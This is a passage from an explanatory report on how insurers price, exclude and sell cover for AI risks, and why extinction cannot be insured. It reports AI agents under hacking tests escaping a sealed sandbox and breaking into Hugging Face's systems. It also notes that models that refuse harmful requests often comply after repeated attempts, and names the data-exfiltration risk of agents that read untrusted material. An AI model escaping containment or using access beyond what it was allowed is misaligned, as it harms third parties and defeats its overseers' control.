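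The tests must also resemble actual use. Trout and colleagues note that a model that refuses a harmful request at first will often comply by the tenth attempt. They also recommend repeating the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, because the results go out of date. The Edinburgh Futures Institute proposes a review after every modification to a system.

Nuclear power provides the best precedent for pricing without much history. Insurers estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had put the odds at 1 in 20,000. Trout and colleagues attribute the insurers' accuracy to their engineers and plant inspections. But those insurers had few reactors to inspect and the technology changed over decades, while an AI insurer has to keep up with many more systems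 that change within months.

Cyber insurance is a closer parallel, and the evidence from it is mixed. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole, and they attribute part of the difference to careful selection and monitoring of customers. But ranking insurers by their results will always show some difference, because lucky insurers end up at the top. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies and by 250 percent across the economy. This may be because insurers made their customers safer or because safer companies were more likely to buy insurance. Many scholars doubt that cyber insurers do much to improve security.

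Tests can show how often one company's system makes mistakes, but not how often thousands of systems will fail together, and nobody can test an update that the supplier hasn't written yet. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that accumulation is the most uncertain part of the price. CyberCube (2026), which sells models of cyber risk, has started work on the catastrophe scenarios they called for, publishing six "event families" to help insurers anticipate losses from AI. Insurers will also need credible estimates of how likely each type of event is and how much it would cost.

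### Are failures becoming rarer?

The estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025 comes from two indexes compiled by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The incident index combines lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a public database of AI incidents. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, how much text and other data models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

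Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell to about 20 percent of its 2023 value. The ratio still falls sharply when any single data source is left out, to between 11 and 31 percent. It also falls in 35 of the 36 versions that leave out two sources. In the exception, only the companies' own disclosures remain in the incident index, and the 2023 data are incomplete.

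The result holds whichever of these sources is used, but all of them may be poor measures of what insurers care about. Trout and colleagues admit that the incident index mixes actual harm with attempts at misuse that companies stopped, and that the public database probably misses a growing share of incidents. The litigation data contain 173 relevant lawsuits over the three years, while the main text of their report cites some 800 filed by American consumers in 2025 alone. Usage is also hard to measure, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which makes use appear to grow faster than it does.

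The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. This covers only one year, and OpenAI may have become better at detecting abuse, which would hide some of the improvement.

Even if the 80 percent fall is real, it would not make shared failures easier to insure. The total number of incidents still nearly quadrupled, and the index counts large and small failures equally. AI could become more reliable in everyday use while the worst possible failure grew, because more companies would trust the same model with more important tasks.

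### Limiting what the insurer owes

For now, insurers deal with accumulation risk by excluding failures that begin with a model supplier and by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A more precise tool is a sublimit, a lower cap within a policy for one kind of loss.

Enforcing these terms requires good records. If a company's agent makes a disastrous payment, the insurer must find out whether the supplier's model or the company's own software caused it. Trout and colleagues want standards that require companies to keep logs that would show this. They also want clearer aggregation clauses, which determine when many claims count as a single event. If 2,000 customers claim after a faulty update, how much the insurer owes and can recover from its reinsurers could depend on that wording.

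Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies adds a $100,000 sublimit for losses from a shared model failure. In the bad year it would owe about $300 million instead of $2.3 billion, so it would need far less capital. The customers' total losses would be the same, and they would have to cover the other $2 billion themselves.

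## Which AI risks do insurers cover and refuse today?

At the end of 2026, most companies that use AI rely on silent cover, meaning insurance policies that neither name AI losses nor exclude them. Only a small group of insurers sells affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. Insurers can also exclude AI losses from a policy, and American insurers have had standard wording for this since January 2026.

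### What the exclusions remove

The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard forms for American insurers. Its three forms change general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation, that insurers call personal and advertising injury. Jergler (2026) reports Verisk's summary of each form in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. CG 40 47 excludes all these harms if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the insurance that covers a company's products and finished work. If a customer were injured after a retailer's chatbot told them to mix two dangerous cleaning fluids, CG 40 47 would exclude the injury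 but CG 40 48 would not.

The scope of these exclusions depends a lot on the words "arising out of". According to an article in the National Law Review, the phrase is broader than most businesspeople expect, because AI may not have to be the only cause of the harm. For example, if a builder uses a chatbot to plan the week's work and an employee drops a hammer on a passer-by, an insurer could try to argue that the injury arose out of the AI-generated schedule. Another National Law Review article notes that courts have yet to test these exclusions, so nobody knows whether that argument would succeed.

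The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that Berkley could invoke the exclusion as soon as a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, however weak the allegation. Ordinary office software now contains AI, so a plaintiff could make that allegation in many lawsuits.

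AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, as *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said it expected claims to become more likely over time. But it told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions for now, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. An AIG spokesman later said the company had the exclusions because it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

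By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of insurers is probably far smaller, because each insurer files separately in each state. CSIS counts just over 60 insurers that filed in 2026. CSIS also cites a news report that state commissioners approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests.

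Insurers with permission to use an exclusion don't have to include it in their policies, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Erin Kenneally, whose new company wants to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, is more alarmed. She says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they write it in, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Both accounts could be right, since even a small share of American business policies represents many companies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most brokers' clients have not checked whether their policies cover AI.

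Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and that it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs did so. Meanwhile, ISO is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

### Who sells AI cover

Four sellers of affirmative cover appear in almost every account of the market. Three of them, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies while established insurers, many of them at Lloyd's, bear the losses.

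| Seller | On sale since | What the policy covers | Highest known limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | 2018 | A model that performs worse than an agreed standard | $50 million |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Model errors, hallucinations, failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Mistakes by AI agents, including data leaks and copyright infringement | $50 million |
| Testudo | January 2026 | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Unknown |

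Munich Re's product is the easiest to price. Munich Re and the customer agree on a measurable standard for one task, such as the share of fraudulent payments that a detection tool must catch. The customer guarantees that standard to its own clients, and Munich Re pays if the tool falls short. Each guarantee has its own limit, and the premium rises with use. AIUC covers a much wider range of mistakes and links its cover to an audit of the customer's AI agents.

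Other insurers add AI coverage to an existing policy. AXA XL added it to its cyber insurance in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models. The addition doesn't cover companies that simply use ChatGPT, and CSIS observes that these companies are the most likely to need coverage.

Affirmative policies have other gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The first restriction could leave even a careful customer without coverage if a supplier replaces the model mid-year. The second could exclude nearly all AI systems, since Anthropic admits that developers cannot fully control what their models do.

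### Cover that insurers never priced

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it, Hindustan Times reports. CSIS attributes a similar figure for AI agents to the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. The two figures may not be independent, because three Aon employees helped write that report.

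Insurance policies that don't mention AI can still cover losses involving it. If a lawyer files a document with citations that a chatbot invented, professional liability insurance may cover the mistake as ordinary careless work. But the insurer could argue that copying a chatbot's answer isn't the professional judgment it agreed to insure. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million in 2024 after criminals used an AI-generated video of its finance chief to trick an employee into transferring money. Crime insurance might cover a loss like that, depending on whether such a video counts as a "direct" communication under the policy.

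Some companies benefit when their insurance policy doesn't mention AI. Older policies often promise cover in broad terms, so a company may be better off with one of them than with a new AI policy full of definitions. This is a problem for insurers, because they have charged nothing for the risk. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, says general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

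Insurers had the same trouble with cyberattacks. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies claimed for cyber losses under policies that insurers had written without cyberattacks in mind. Lloyd's then gave its insurers until 2020 to state in their property reinsurance contracts whether they covered such losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. An insurer could meet it by stating that it covers AI or by excluding it. Every exclusion would create a potential customer for AIUC, where Trout works.

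The Geneva Association has published a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS calls it a map of what insurers don't cover, but the table makes coverage look narrower than it is, because a company needs only one policy to pay for each loss. If a hiring tool discriminates against applicants, for example, employment practices insurance can cover the claim even though the company's cyber policy would not.

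### How 26 products treat 55 threats

Leung and colleagues made a much larger table of this kind, comparing 55 ways AI can cause a loss with 26 items from the insurance market: 14 affirmative products, six older kinds of policy and six exclusions. Three people independently coded every combination as covered, silent, excluded or lacking a public position, then discussed their disagreements. They used product pages, regulatory filings and press reports, and language models helped them find sources and check consistency. They did not examine the contracts that customers sign.

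They found no relevant public position for 969 of the 1,430 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 53 percent as covered, 28 percent as silent and 20 percent as excluded.

The coding rules bias these figures toward cover. Leung and colleagues count a risk as covered if the seller's marketing names it, and they accept that this gives an upper bound. They count exclusions much more strictly. They record the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, though they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. They treat the filings by AIG, Great American and three other insurers the same way because so little of the wording is public.

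The table also gives every product equal weight, so a startup's policy with a handful of customers counts as much as cyber insurance, which insurers sell to companies everywhere. This is why 28 percent of the coded positions can be silent even though Aon says silent policies hold more than 90 percent of the risk. If Aon's figure is accurate, it is more useful for working out who would pay after a disaster.

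Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers. Several sellers cover first-tier threats, which include hallucinations, copyright infringement and leaks of sensitive information. For second-tier threats, such as employees using AI tools without permission, customers depend mostly on silent cover. Insurers actively exclude third-tier threats. Deepfake fraud is the most frequent recent threat in the companion study of incidents, but only three products cover it, while seven cover model drift.

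The fourth tier contains three very different risks that fall outside conventional private insurance. One is an AI system that can read private data, takes in untrusted material and can send messages to the outside world. Attackers can trick such a system into handing over the data, so the owner should remove one of the three abilities before seeking insurance. Another is "AI-washing", when a company misrepresents what its AI can do. Insurers have long refused to pay for deliberate falsehoods, and this applies equally to falsehoods about AI.

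The third is the failure of a foundation model that many companies share. Leung and colleagues consider it the only one of the three that is a new problem for insurance. They found no public product that covers one such failure across many insurers' clients. Such a product would protect insurers when thousands of claims arrive together and pooling no longer helps. A single company's claim could still succeed, because they code AIUC's policy and standard cyber insurance as silent on these failures.

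### What insurers and their customers say

Aon's Kevin Kalinich worries about a supplier's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", as he told the Financial Times in November 2025. If 10,000 companies each lost $5 million, the losses would total $50 billion, the point at which Trout and colleagues expect private cover to run out.

AI developers reach the limit of available cover much sooner. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. A year later, Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers were willing and able to pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, agreed in the same article that there was too little cover of every kind, but said this was changing.

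A shortage of money can't explain the gap. OpenAI's reported $300 million of coverage is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout considers the most any one company can buy. Kalinich says the industry lacks capacity for developers, meaning the capital that insurers are willing to commit to this risk. They could commit more if they understood the risk better or liked the price.

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in the prospectus for its planned share sale, filed in October 2026. It warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The prospectus also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is close to what Trout wrote in 2024, but comes from a company that builds the technology. However, companies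 going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic has already faced a loss that its insurance didn't fully cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance covered less than that. The loss came from one lawsuit against one company, not from a catastrophe for society.

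Underwriters admit they know little about AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the market in mid-2025 and found that their answers mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI, and they collected little information about it when they sold a policy. CSIS reports that 86 percent of Lloyd's underwriters expect their customers to use more AI over the next two or three years. These answers are good evidence that underwriters are worried and poorly informed, but not of how large the losses will be.

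In *Insights*, Eling, Jia and Wang describe a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums to get it.

Survey respondents can say they want insurance without having to buy it, and a 10 percent higher premium may not buy much more cover. A company that now pays $100,000 a year would add $10,000. In the earlier example of a model failure that happens once a century, $1 million of cover cost about $27,600 a year, so the extra $10,000 would buy roughly $360,000 of cover. Jia is also a director at the Geneva Association, whose members would like to find such demand.

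### Who would pay for the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the agents' safeguards for the test. The agents stole credentials and moved through Hugging Face's internal systems for most of four days, though CSIS reports that they did not touch customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that settled who owed what.

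*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a British law firm that represents companies in disputes, goes through the insurance policies that might cover an attack like this one. The two companies' policies could differ from the typical wording it describes.

| Policy | What it might pay for | Likely dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face's cyber insurance | Investigation, repairs, lost business | Few, unless the policy excludes AI |
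| OpenAI's cyber insurance | Claims by the victim | Whether an agent acting on someone else's computers is a "system failure" |
| OpenAI's professional liability insurance | Claims over careless testing | What OpenAI itself did wrong |
| OpenAI's general liability insurance | Claims by people with no contract with OpenAI | AI exclusions, and the legal basis of the claim |
| OpenAI's directors' and officers' insurance | Lawsuits by shareholders, investigations by regulators | Exclusions for AI or for deliberate misconduct |

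The victim of a cyberattack by AI is in the best position to claim on insurance. Cyber policies typically cover unauthorized access whether a person or an AI is responsible, and exclusions for attacks by AI are still uncommon. Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist these exclusions fiercely because they would make cyber policies worth much less.

A plaintiff suing OpenAI would have to show more than that an agent went out of control. Professional liability insurance generally requires a wrongful act, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Coverage under some cyber and technology policies also depends on how they define "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, the insurer may owe nothing for what an agent does.

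Intent would be harder to settle, because many policies don't cover harm that the customer causes on purpose, and these agents carried out what looked like a deliberate attack. Stewarts argues that intent is a state of a human mind, so insurers should not treat an agent's plan as the company's own. An insurer might answer that people at OpenAI chose to turn off the safeguards and told the agents to practice hacking. A court would then have to examine what those people instructed and how well they supervised the test.

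The insurer and the operator could also disagree about how many events there were. Suppose an AI agent breaks into 40 companies and costs each $800,000, or $32 million in total. The operator's policy has a $1 million deductible and pays at most $10 million per event. If the break-ins count as one event, the insurer pays $10 million. If they count as 40, each loss is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. But if each company had lost $3 million, the operator would prefer 40 events, because the insurer would owe $2 million for each, or $80 million in total. An annual cap in the policy could reduce that amount.

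Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the AI community's defenses. That is twice the highest known limit for a specialist AI policy, though it is a demand rather than a measured loss. The insurance industry could easily pay such a sum, but it is unclear whether any insurer has promised to.

### What a refusal proves

Insurers may exclude AI out of caution. AIG's filing fits this explanation because it cost little and gave the company the option to exclude AI later. Lockton Re's remark fits too, because insurers often prefer to exclude a risk until someone has modeled it.

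Insurers may also exclude AI risks so that they can sell the cover separately. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on AI exclusions, says insurers excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies to create a new category of product, and are now using the "same playbook" for AI. Her account implies that insurers think they can cover the risk at a profit.

An insurer may also refuse a risk because no insurer can cover it, which can be tested by checking whether anyone else sells the cover. Several specialists insure hallucinations, so other insurers exclude them by choice. Nobody in the study by Leung and colleagues sells protection against the accumulated losses from a shared model's failure. Developers seeking billions in cover are an intermediate case, because they can pay but can't find a seller, even though insurers provide that much cover to other industries.

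Most of the people who describe these gaps would profit from filling them. Trout and three of his co-authors, Tom Fehring, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, work for AIUC. Lewin-Smith runs Testudo. Aon and Marsh are insurance brokers, and Aon calls AI data centers the market's "biggest ever opportunity". They all gain if companies worry about their existing policies, but not if companies conclude that AI is impossible to insure, so their admissions on that point are more credible than their warnings about existing policies.

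Trout and colleagues make such an admission when they list failures of model suppliers among the "currently uninsurable" risks that insurers should exclude. Excluding these risks would also protect AIUC's backers from a year of ruinous losses, so the advice isn't entirely against interest. Leung and colleagues reach the same conclusion and declare no financial interest in the companies they studied, but they take part of their argument from Kalinich.

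They expect insurers to soon add explicit sublimits or exclusions for failures that begin with a model supplier. If insurers do this while raising their limits for other AI losses, that will suggest these shared failures exceed what the private market can cover. If insurers instead cut back on all AI coverage, caution will be the better explanation.

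## Why can human extinction not be insured at any price?

Human extinction cannot be insured at any price because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Insurance collects premiums before a loss and pays the people who suffer it. After extinction there would be no insurer, no policyholder or heir to receive the money, and nothing to buy with it. More capital, better data or a higher premium might one day persuade insurers to cover the failure of a shared AI model, but none of these would make extinction insurable.

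Human extinction can't be insured because no sensible customer would buy the cover. An insurer could offer $1 billion of it for $1 a year and hold no capital against it, but the customer would get nothing for the dollar, since nobody would be left to claim. Cover for shared model failures, by contrast, has willing customers but no insurers to sell it.

Governments cannot insure against existential risks either. According to Trout, states have a financial reason to insure ordinary disasters because they can't credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry afterward, so they may as well collect fees beforehand. That reason doesn't apply to existential risks, because a government would be as unable to pay as everyone else.

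The argument applies to extinction from any cause and at any probability, so it is not evidence of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

### What money cannot replace

In "The Demand for Insurance and Protection" (1977), Philip Cook and Daniel Graham studied losses that money cannot undo. If the premium equals the expected payout, their rule is to buy cover until an extra dollar would be worth as much after the loss as without it. Someone whose car burns needs money for another car, so full cover makes sense. Someone who loses the only photographs of a dead parent may be far more upset, but has no more use for money than before, so would buy little or no cover. The amount of cover to buy therefore depends on how the loss changes the value of an extra dollar, not on how much it hurts. Extinction would hurt as much as any loss could, but an extra dollar would be worth nothing afterward because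 no one would be left to spend it.

"Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection" (1972), by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, distinguishes three ways to deal with a possible loss. With market insurance, people pay premiums to receive money if the loss occurs. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as a sprinkler does in a fire. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as careful wiring does. Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance can encourage self-protection if safer customers pay lower premiums.

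Trout lists ways insurers can reduce harm, such as funding safety research and lobbying for stricter regulation. Insurers have a financial reason to do this when fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But an insurer of extinction would never face a claim, so preventing extinction would save it nothing on its policies.

### Why zero cover can go with heavy spending on prevention

Suppose a person has $80,000 to spend and faces a one-time 1 percent chance of human extinction. The table compares three uses of $1,000. One of them, a prevention program, works only if everyone contributes.

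| Use of $1,000 | Left to spend if humanity survives | Benefit after extinction | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary spending | $80,000 | None | 1% |
| $100,000 of extinction cover | $79,000 | None | 1% |
| Prevention program | $79,000 | None | 0.9% |

The cover costs the same as its nominal expected payout, which would be a fair price for fire insurance. Here the buyer is poorer if humanity survives and no better off if it doesn't. The prevention program costs the same but cuts the chance of death by 0.1 percentage points. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, the reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, ten times its cost.

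The same result holds for any figures. Let *y* be income, *δ* the chance of extinction, *q* the amount of cover and *π* its price per dollar. Let *u* be the value a person gets from spending, and *v* the value assigned to extinction. With cover, the expected value is

(1 − *δ*)*u*(*y* − *πq*) + *δv*.

Buying more cover lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the best *q* is zero at any positive price. If the person instead spends *x* on prevention, *δ* falls as *x* rises, and the best amount satisfies

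−*δ*′(*x*)[*u*(*y* − *x*) − *v*] = (1 − *δ*(*x*))*u*′(*y* − *x*).

The left side is the benefit of the last dollar spent on prevention, and the right side is the spending it displaces. The term in square brackets is the whole value of surviving, which can be enormous but does not affect the choice of insurance coverage.

One person's $1,000 would barely change the odds of extinction, and everyone benefits from prevention whether or not they paid for it. People acting alone would therefore spend too little on prevention, even if they all agreed on the figures.

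### How much prevention is worth buying?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones models this choice for the whole economy. He starts from the $10 million value of life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per head.

His baseline has a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

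| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

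Sometimes the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero. Jones derives an approximate test that multiplies three factors: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than the risk reduction is worth. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is justified. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

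Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and the other uncertain figures over similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65 percent of runs it was at least 1 percent of GDP, which for the United States is more than $310 billion a year. In 33 percent it was zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

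The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones therefore tries nearly every possibility, so the 8.1 percent average depends on the ranges he chose. Narrower ranges around a pessimistic guess would give a much lower figure. Jones also uses the value of life beyond its usual purpose, applying to the death of everyone a figure that agencies use for small risks to some people. He compares his results with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, but concedes there is little sense that this response was optimal.

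Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh faster growth against the risk of an AI takeover and find that society spends far too little on safety. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the welfare of distant generations. These arguments support an increase in spending more strongly than they support any particular amount. Even someone who distrusts Jones's percentages would have reason to move from very little spending to somewhat more.

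### What if the expected loss is infinite?

Jones can calculate a best amount because he puts a finite value on survival. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how the calculation can break down without such a limit, a result known as the dismal theorem. He started from the fact that the odds of disasters outside past experience are hard to learn. Uncertainty about those odds fattens the tail of the distribution, so extreme outcomes keep more weight than they would if the odds were known.

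His example was the warming that might eventually follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. After combining 22 studies and adding a rough allowance for gases the warming itself would release, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". In his abstract model, fat tails and unlimited losses make the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people today should give up almost everything to provide that extra unit.

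The expected loss from a series of increasingly severe disasters can be infinite even if each is much less likely than the one before. Suppose each disaster is a hundredth as likely as the last and leaves people a tenth as much to live on. If the loss of welfare grows 100-fold each time, every disaster adds the same amount to the expected loss, so an endless series adds up to infinity. If the loss grows only 10-fold, each disaster adds a tenth as much as the last, and the total is finite.

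In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) used a formula of this kind to show that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In his version, the value of consuming *c* is proportional to −*c*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, where *α* is above 1 and a higher *α* means a stronger aversion to risk. The probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, where a lower *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if *k* + 2 − *α* is above zero. The series above has a *k* of 1, so the expected loss becomes infinite when *α* reaches 3.

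Nordhaus, a Yale economist, also thought the theorem's assumption about human preferences was unrealistic. If falling to zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. Societies don't behave like that, and a large but finite penalty for zero consumption avoids the result. When he examined past collapses in consumption, he found the tail of their distribution too thin for the theorem to apply.

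His other objection is that the theorem describes a danger but doesn't include any policy for dealing with it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, those asteroids should not affect the choice among policies, however much they add to the expected loss.

Weitzman had already limited his own model by placing a very large value on avoiding the end of civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life. With that limit, the answer is finite but depends heavily on the number chosen. Nordhaus accepted that tail events can matter a great deal, and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about his particular formulation. The warning about sensitivity still applies to AI, since there is no history of AI catastrophes to show how thick the tail is.

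The theorem also differs from the case of extinction because an extra unit of consumption is enormously valuable to people who have almost nothing, but has no value once nobody is alive. Demand for cover would therefore rise as the possible disaster got worse, then drop to zero at extinction.

### Can interest rates reveal the danger?

Nobody would buy insurance against extinction, so its odds can't be estimated from a premium. Interest rates might provide an estimate instead. Someone who expects the world to end in 20 years has a reason to take out a 30-year loan and spend the money, and little reason to save. If enough people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

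Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, make this argument with a standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *g* is the growth of consumption, *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and *ρ* combines impatience with the yearly chance of death. With *ρ* at 1 percent, *σ* at 1 and growth of 1 percent, the rate is 2 percent. Adding a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 4 percent. If AI instead made the economy grow 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent, because people who expect to be rich soon also have little reason to save.

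In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. The 30-year rate was 1.6 percent in May 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). In March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

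A low rate is good evidence against a widespread expectation of 30 percent growth, but much weaker evidence against extinction. With a rate of 1.6 percent and growth of 1 percent, the equation leaves 0.6 percent for *ρ*. If people were otherwise perfectly patient, all of that could be a yearly chance of extinction, or about one in six over 30 years. People are surely somewhat impatient, so the highest risk consistent with the rate is smaller, but nobody knows the degree of impatience precisely enough to rule out a risk of several percent.

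Other forces can also hide the signal by lowering interest rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about future growth lowers rates by making people save more as a precaution. Fear of a disaster with survivors has a similar effect, because a safe bond would then pay out when people most needed the money. In an economic model by Caleb Maresca, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

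Markets would also be weak at correcting a mistake about extinction. An investor who spots an underpriced share can buy it and wait for others to notice, but one who correctly foresees extinction can profit only by selling before it happens, if others come to share the fear, or by spending borrowed money in the meantime. Lenders limit how much anyone can borrow.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tracked US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple account of growth and extinction, they should have risen. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

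In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. If the second effect had lasted after all 30 releases, the declines would total nearly 3 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability at least that high. Such a high probability is hard to reconcile with low long-term interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, including wealthy households that save their gains from AI in safe bonds, and say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

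Comparing the prices of two assets doesn't get around the problem. An ordinary government bond and a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens, might both be due in 2040. Extinction before then would make both worthless, so fear of it lowers both prices by the same proportion. The ratio of their prices therefore reflects only what investors think about futures in which someone is left to collect. Andrews and Farboodi show that this is true of any two assets that pay at the same time.

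Corporate investment in AI suggests that firms expect it to raise growth, but it can't show how likely they think extinction is, because a data center earns money only if its customers survive. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, point out that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

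### When people survive

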